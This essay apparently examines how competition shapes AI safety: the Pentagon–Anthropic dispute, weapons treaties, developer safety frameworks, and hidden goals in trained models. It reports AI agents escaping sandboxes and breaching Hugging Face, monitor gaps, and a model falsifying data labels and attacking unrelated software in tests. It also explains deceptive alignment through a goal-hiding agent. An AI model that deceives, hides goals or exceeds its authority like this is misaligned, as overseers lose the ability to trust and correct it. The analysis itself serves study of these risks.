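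In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better technology might remove the first objection but could strengthen the second, since a more capable system would be better at surveillance.

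The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law required, and he accused the company of demanding a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said in a meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations except through its usage policy.

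Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. If the company did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

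OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes, but said that its AI would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit depends on rules that the government can change, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would remain if those rules changed. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Axios had reported earlier in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

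### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that the first law covered sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but could not punish a critic in this way.

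The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so openly and with "noble intentions". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority also found that the Pentagon excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

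Both rulings remain in effect, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

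### Did the Pentagon reject a restriction that everyone could read?

The dispute was largely transparent. Both sides had the text of the restrictions and had argued over it for months, and newspapers had reported their positions. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That demand applied to all suppliers, however their models behaved, so even a perfect description of Claude would not have satisfied it. His remark about other vendors shows the competitive pressure, since a supplier that kept the restriction could lose the work to one that didn't.

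But this explains the loss of a contract better than it explains the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions without calling them a security risk, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". If Lin is right, the government was punishing public criticism as well as choosing a supplier. Criticism is as visible as a contract term, but a market that removes companies for criticising the government is different from one that removes them for keeping safeguards.

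Claude's opacity was also a concern. In his memo, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and the appeals court accepted the worry that a defence system using Claude might fail to engage when soldiers needed it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Someone who could predict every refusal would have less reason to fear that the system would fail when needed.

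The evidence for the fear was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the appeals court. The first was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin's account of an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adds that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The second was that Anthropic had allegedly claimed that a military operation would breach its terms. Lin found that an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

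She also found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or alter a model after delivery. The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed military version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority was instead concerned with what Anthropic could train into a model before delivery.

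People can misdescribe a restriction in public even when its text is available, as happened in this dispute. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, but RedState reports that the company had allowed Claude to help develop weapons.

Most of the possible victims, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near an autonomous weapon, had no part in the negotiation and can't choose a different supplier for the Pentagon. But the dispute didn't show that anyone had suffered such harm. Permission for all lawful uses doesn't mean that the Pentagon has used a language model to kill people without approval, and the Pentagon's own rules still apply. Anthropic also stayed in business after one powerful buyer rejected it, and listed its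 shares in November at a valuation that the interviewer put at almost $2 trillion.

### Why commanders also want control

A weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill the soldiers it is supposed to protect. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Careless automation is therefore also a disadvantage in military competition. The Pentagon's complaint that Claude might refuse an order was a demand for predictability too, but the Pentagon wanted the weapon to attack when ordered, and civilians' safety may depend on it not attacking.

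US Directive 3000.09 is meant to provide some of this control. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must generally review a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself before the Pentagon develops it, and again before troops receive it. Developers must also test whether it works as intended in realistic conditions.

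The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each attack. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks are exempt from its reviews, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The rules are loosest where requiring human approval would be the greatest military disadvantage, as the argument from speed would predict. The directive is a policy rather than a law or a treaty, so the department's leaders can rewrite it. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 refers to the version of January 2023.

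A treaty could bind rivals as well. In November 2026, the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate binding rules within a year. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one determined opponent can block negotiations.

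Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the conference instead gave experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Better information might make some weapons predictable enough to fall outside the first ban, but the ban on weapons that target people would apply however well they were understood.

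States have accepted limits on weapons before. In 1995, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. Armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers, so they lost little by giving up those lasers.

Landmines are in some ways a close parallel, because a mine kills without anyone approving the attack and everybody knows how it works. Many of the victims are civilians, some of whom step on a mine years after the war. More than 160 states joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Most members have kept the ban, so known harm to civilians can persuade states to give up a useful weapon. But some of the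 states with most to fear from a rival outside the treaty decided that keeping the ban was too dangerous, and that decision didn't depend on any new or mistaken belief about mines.

### What secrecy hides

Armies at war publish videos of successful strikes and have good reasons to hide their failures, so outsiders can't work out how often guidance software hits the wrong vehicle. Rival commanders may not know either. Full publicity might make armies more cautious about the software if those errors are common, or spread it faster if they are rare.

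Military use of language models is also hard to observe. Anthropic couldn't view the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and the public knows even less about how the department uses models from Anthropic's competitors. In both Ukraine and the American dispute, people can know the broad objective, but most of the conduct and many of the consequences stay secret.

Secrecy can itself encourage rivals to stop requiring human approval. A general who can't tell whether the enemy's weapons still wait for a person's permission may assume that they don't, much as American planners once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Secrecy also makes agreements harder to enforce. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement. Full transparency would let each side see whether the other was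 keeping its promise. Without it, observers can't tell whether states have rejected a binding limit because they want autonomous weapons regardless of what their rivals do, or because they couldn't check that their rivals had given them up.

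## What AI developers publicly commit to under competition

AI developers publish some of their safety rules, so rivals can read them, whereas armies keep much of what they do with AI secret. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also published what they may do if a rival is less careful. Readers can use these texts to check whether openly acknowledged rivalry weakens safeguards. The people who would suffer most from a weak safeguard, such as the victims of a cyberattack, are often not the developer's customers, so they can't protect themselves by switching supplier.

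### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High without adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

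The framework also lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

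This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk that one developer adds to what others already cause. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with a cyberattack, and two companies offer equally capable models. If one model has no safeguards, all 100 attackers can use it, so the second company can remove its own safeguards without adding any attacks. The first company can then make the same argument for not restoring its safeguards. Both companies are right about their marginal risk, but they could have stopped all 100 attackers if both had kept their safeguards.

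OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far competition can lower safeguards. Suppose two companies with the same clause have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third company without it releases a model with safeguards rated 3. The first two can each drop to 4, but neither can use the other's drop as a reason to go lower. If the third company then falls to 1, they can drop to 2. Such a clause can't start a race to the bottom, but it can let the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their safeguards.

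OpenAI can use the clause only if it can see what its rivals do. If a rival hid its lack of safeguards well enough, OpenAI couldn't confirm it and would have to keep its own safeguards, which transparency could allow it to weaken.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under it, and permission to weaken safeguards is much weaker evidence than an actual weakening would be. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't attach the clause's three conditions to that judgement.

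### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic could always revise the policy, including this pledge.

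Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, removed the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

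Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version, and some of them don't concern competition. One is that the company often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic says this uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

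That problem comes from uncertainty about what models can do. If everyone could have seen exactly how dangerous a model was, governments might have acted, and Anthropic might not have had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that the most demanding safeguards may be technically impossible for one company to build. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. A monopolist would face the same difficulty but could wait for a solution without losing customers to a rival.

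The new policy replaces the pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
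| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first row resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, where the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. The promise in the second row resembles Tennenholtz's program, which keeps supervision only if the other program would. But a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this second promise. Secrecy is enough because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information.

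Transparency would affect the two companies' policies differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, so better information about a careless rival could loosen them. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it can show that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, so better information about careful rivals would tighten its safeguards.

Anthropic also kept some unconditional commitments. It said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it had been able to introduce alone at reasonable cost. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of these goals. It also clarified that it could still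 pause whenever it thought fit, though it had given up the obligation to do so.

### Stated reasons and the missing comparison

Policy texts are good evidence of what a company has promised but poor evidence of its motives. A company could write the same paragraph about collective action because it sincerely believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe, or because it wanted to sell its next model sooner. Anthropic could have both motives, and its own staff might not know how much each mattered.

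The text of a commitment also can't show what the company would have done without rivals. A monopolist might have kept the pledge to pause, or might never have made it. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since done the same. Some of these companies may have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than a competitor, in which case rivalry helped spread the kind of commitment it later weakened.

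Comparing how each company's safeguards changed as its rivals drew closer would help show the effect of competition, but there are only a few leading developers, and they rewrite their policies for several reasons at once. Internal records could be more informative. For instance, a draft that managers weakened a week after a competitor's release would be better evidence than any published explanation.

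### Developers that held back

In the second half of 2026, several developers slowed down despite strong competition. OpenAI did so most visibly, after a July incident in which AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI described the pause as a two-week halt to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release.

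The extra safeguards also used computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20 units of computing for every 100 units of other work, a company with a fixed number of computers would do about 17% less other work. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that capacity for other work.

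OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its most capable models in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. By then, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had moved this training into offline environments and set its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

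Those models found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

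OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, and acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

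Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

OpenAI's record on its own Critical threshold is harder to judge. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI gave a Critical cybersecurity rating to GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one it shelved. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced requests of this kind. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it gave a small group of vetted customers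 GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model with the same rating.

The 2025 framework promised a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so these releases don't clearly break the promise. But OpenAI wrote the specification, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI set itself a demanding standard or one it could already meet. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was rewriting the framework in August, but its September assessment still linked to the 2025 announcement, so it seems not to have finished the update in time.

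### What made restraint affordable?

The restraint was partly in the developers' own interest. A model that breaks out of its test environment can damage the company that built it, and the *Preparedness Framework* lists attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority. Boudry and Friederich would therefore expect competition to discourage this kind of disobedience. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is thus weak evidence that a developer will give up a model that serves its customers well but harms other people.

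Outsiders also had some power over OpenAI. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue, complain to a regulator or take their business elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what these responses could cost it, so it's unclear how much they influenced its decisions.

The pauses also did OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. One lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, and because they affected training and internal use, OpenAI could presumably keep selling the models it had already released. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer probably did more harm. But a delay does less harm when rivals are delaying too, and Anthropic and Meta were holding something back at around the same time. Nothing public shows that the companies agreed to slow down together, and they may simply have faced similar problems.

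Another explanation, which Anthropic's policy makes explicit, would be that a developer had a large lead over its competitors. It fits poorly here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can't all have been far ahead of one another.

Government attention may have mattered more. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that in June President Trump had already ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release. A developer that caused another serious incident could expect stricter rules.

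These explanations all predict roughly what happened, so the pauses don't help distinguish between them. The pauses do rule out the strongest version of the claim about rivalry, that no developer can slow down at all. A harder test would be whether a developer would spend years maintaining an expensive safeguard that protects only people outside the company, while a close competitor visibly does without it.

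### Revealing conduct and penalising it

Some people in the industry have tried to get AI developers to slow down together. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

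An embedded evaluator can discover things that a company would rather not publish, but it can only report them unless the company also gives it the power to stop a release. In their review, METR and Redwood could only describe the weaknesses they found, and OpenAI decided what to repair.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes a little further by asking companies to set up internal machinery. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

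1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Companies would usually pay their own auditors, and the accord doesn't specify in detail what those auditors must test. A company could therefore technically comply by hiring a lenient auditor.

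CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. When the companies made these commitments, there was no evidence yet of whether they would meet the deadlines.

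The two firms in the earlier example kept their supervisors when they faced a fine, but not when they only had more information. The accord provides information but imposes no fine. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, which could add a penalty.

Illinois requires audits by law, so they don't depend on a company's goodwill. The law's effect on competition depends on what happens after a bad audit. If the only penalty is for failing to carry out the audit, a company could publish an alarming result and carry on. A penalty for the dangerous conduct would make cutting safeguards less profitable. But a state can't easily bind developers that operate entirely outside its reach, and they could still undercut those it does bind.

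Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards, which it thinks could help solve collective action problems and prevent countries' rules from fragmenting. Someone would still have to enforce these standards against any country that preferred to attract the developers others had turned away, as some countries do in Critch's story about automated companies.

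Measures that only reveal conduct can still have some influence on a company whose promises depend on what its rivals do. Credible audits could provide the evidence that would oblige Anthropic to match its competitors' precautions. But audits showing that one competitor had failed could release Anthropic from that promise and give OpenAI grounds to use its clause.

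## How known objectives differ from hidden goals

An auditor can catch a company that quietly cuts its safeguards, but may miss a goal that the company hasn't noticed in its own system. Such a goal can appear without any competition, such as when a monopolist trains a single system.

### A goal that training produces by accident

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explained how a trained system could have a goal that its programmers never wrote down. Programmers choose an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. The trained system may itself search through possible plans for the one that best serves some goal, and that goal is whatever happened to produce good scores.

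In the simplest example, a system learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. The programmers reward it for reaching doors, but a system that heads for anything red would score just as well. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the red objects. The system isn't deceiving anyone, and a single test with a blue door would reveal the problem.

Deceptive alignment is harder to expose, because the system behaves well for as long as its developers could still correct it. Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions for it:

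1. The system's goal extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters, so it matters to the system what later versions of itself will do.
2. The system can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

One example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts. The first two are training, the only time the developers can modify it. If it goes to B in training, it reaches B once, and the developers then change its goal to A. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three attempts. An agent that knew all this would therefore do better by going to A during training.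 With *n* attempts after training, it would reach B *n* times instead of once, so the longer it is used, the more it gains by hiding its goal.

If the system doesn't meet the first condition, it has no reason to protect its goal and will act on it at once, where developers can see the result. Without the second, it has no reason to give up anything now. Without the third, it gains nothing by waiting, though believing that the threat will end is enough to meet this condition, even if the belief is mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and in 2019 they had no example of a system that met all three.

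Researchers distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The objective that programmers write may differ from what they intended, or the goal that the system learns may differ from the objective they wrote. Competitive selection for a known objective can produce harmful behaviour without either mistake. A company could intend to maximise the time people spend in its app, write exactly that objective, and get a system that pursues it. The harm would come from the difference between what the company wants and what is good for other people.

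### What recent tests have found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the company and two outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, came closest to finding something hidden. In a simulated research task about AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and sometimes repeated its false claims when a person followed up. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would damage welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs; the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The model may have had an unintended preference, or just a bad habit that an explanation was enough to suppress.

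The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the challenges in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives a higher rate for Astra in AISI's tests, 29.2% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably from a different set of runs.

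These are serious failures, but they don't look much like a hidden goal. Astra was trying to solve the problem the evaluators had set, it often discussed the task's limits in its written reasoning before exceeding them, and a clearer instruction prevented nearly all of the attacks. AISI also doesn't know how much of this behaviour was due to Astra suspecting a simulation. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

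Some of OpenAI's results are evidence against hidden goals. The company had Astra carry out the next step of 54,218 past tasks in a simulation, using tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing access controls, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor never missed such a plan and the tasks were a random sample, the true rate would be below about 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence.

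But the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which may leave things out. A deceptively aligned system would also behave well in any test it recognised. In its reasoning, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test on 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo found such remarks in 41–51% of its own samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra could do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

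Current models seem to meet part of the second condition, since they sometimes reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. None of these results shows that a model has a goal that extends across changes to it, or that it expects the threat of modification to end. Astra can sometimes hide misbehaviour when researchers tell it to, but this doesn't show that it has a motive to do so.

### Two routes to a harmful system

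| | Known objective under competition | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Where does the objective come from?** | The owner chooses it, or owners who choose it outlast the rest | Training produces it without anyone choosing it |
| **Who gains from it?** | The owner, and often the customer | Possibly no person at all |
| **Why does it persist?** | An owner who gave it up alone would lose customers, money or battles | The system scores well, so its developers see nothing to correct |
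| **What would reveal it?** | Reading the contract, code or accounts, if they aren't already public | Tests that the system can't recognise, or ways of reading its internal workings |
| **What would stop it?** | A rule, price or agreement that binds rivals | Finding it before release, then retraining or withdrawing the system |

Known objectives and hidden goals need different remedies, so treating one problem as the other could waste a lot of effort. Better methods for detecting secret goals would not stop software from raising rents when its owner wants it to. A treaty between rivals wouldn't remove a hidden goal, although it could give developers more time to look for one.

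One way to sort real cases is to ask whether anyone would still deploy a system if its owner published its true objective. X published the code for its ranking system and went on using it. Sellers would also keep using their pricing software, and armies their guided drones.

If a deceptively aligned system's real goal were published, the developer would usually withdraw the system. War could be an exception, since leaders may prefer risky weapons to certain defeat, as in Hendrycks's example. If those leaders knew the weapons' real goal and used them anyway, the goal would no longer be hidden, and competition would explain why the weapons stayed in use. In strategic delegation, an owner would want to publish an aggressive objective, because it helps the owner only if rivals know about it.

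A "yes" doesn't show that a system is harmful, since people would also keep using a chess program. The question also covers only the objective, whereas the buyers in *Moloch's Bargain* lacked the product description. The same question is therefore worth asking about a system's capability, conduct and consequences.

### Is opacity necessary?

The game with two firms and their supervisors shows that competition can, in principle, spread a system that causes ordinary harm even when everyone involved understands it. TikTok is the closest real example, since it seems to harm even students who refuse to use it. Few people know in detail how TikTok ranks videos, but learning those details wouldn't let one student move the whole campus to something else.

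Catastrophe is harder to explain when the objectives are known. A landlord can profit from high rents and a general can win with autonomous drones, but the people running companies would not knowingly fund a disaster that kills them too. If competition leads to one, it seems that somebody must have misjudged something.

The first reply is that each competitor may add only a little to a shared risk. Suppose five developers can each remove their own safeguard. Each removal adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, and gives that developer a benefit worth 2% of what it would lose in the disaster. Each developer gains by removing its safeguard, whatever the others do. But if all five do so, each gets a 2% benefit and faces five percentage points of added risk, so all are worse off, even though they knew this beforehand.

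This reply is weaker when there are few developers. If the risks add up, a developer with these values will never add more than two percentage points of risk, so five developers together will never knowingly accept more than 10%, while fifty could reach certain ruin. When there are only a few, each needs a much larger reason to take the risk, and they can make a deal more easily, as Shulman argued about governments.

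A team can have enough reason to accept a known risk of disaster if losing to a rival seems just as bad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two such teams, five races in twelve end in disaster. Both teams know these odds, so they are accepting a high risk of disaster, though not a certainty.

A second reply is that people may approach ruin in small steps, each of which seems worth taking. This reply is weaker under full transparency, because people who can see where the steps lead would stop before the dangerous one. They would also refuse any early step that would take away their power to refuse later ones. Small steps are therefore a good explanation when people lack foresight, but people who have it would need some other pressure to continue, such as a rival who has already taken the step.

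The people who make a decision may also not be the ones it harms. A company's owners could knowingly profit from a change that leaves most people without work or influence, and a government could knowingly accept a danger that will mostly affect other countries or people born a century later. This conflict of interest can explain a catastrophe for most of humanity, but not one that the decision-makers expect to share.

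The strongest objection is that disagreement about consequences is a form of opacity. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and competition can leave the decision to the most optimistic. Suppose five developers would each hold back a system if they knew the true risk, but each has an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating it. There is then a 67% chance that at least one releases it. The others may follow to keep up, even though they judged the risk correctly.

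The rejoinder is right about such a race, since full transparency includes seeing the consequences. But developers could publish every test result and still disagree about what a more powerful system will do next year. No disclosure rule can reveal the future, so if transparency requires knowing it, the claim that catastrophe requires opacity offers little practical guidance.

Even if everyone correctly believes that a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, competition could still lead them to take that risk. So opacity isn't necessary for competition to create a risk of catastrophe. Opacity is much closer to being necessary when catastrophe would be certain and would affect the people who could prevent it.

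### When competition makes AI harder to read

Opacity can also result from competition. Much of what developers know about their models' reasoning comes from the "chain of thought", the text that a model writes while working on a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why models write it. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, which isn't enough for a hard question. Since 2024, models have been able to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Developers adopted this to make models more capable, and it happened to let people read part of the reasoning.

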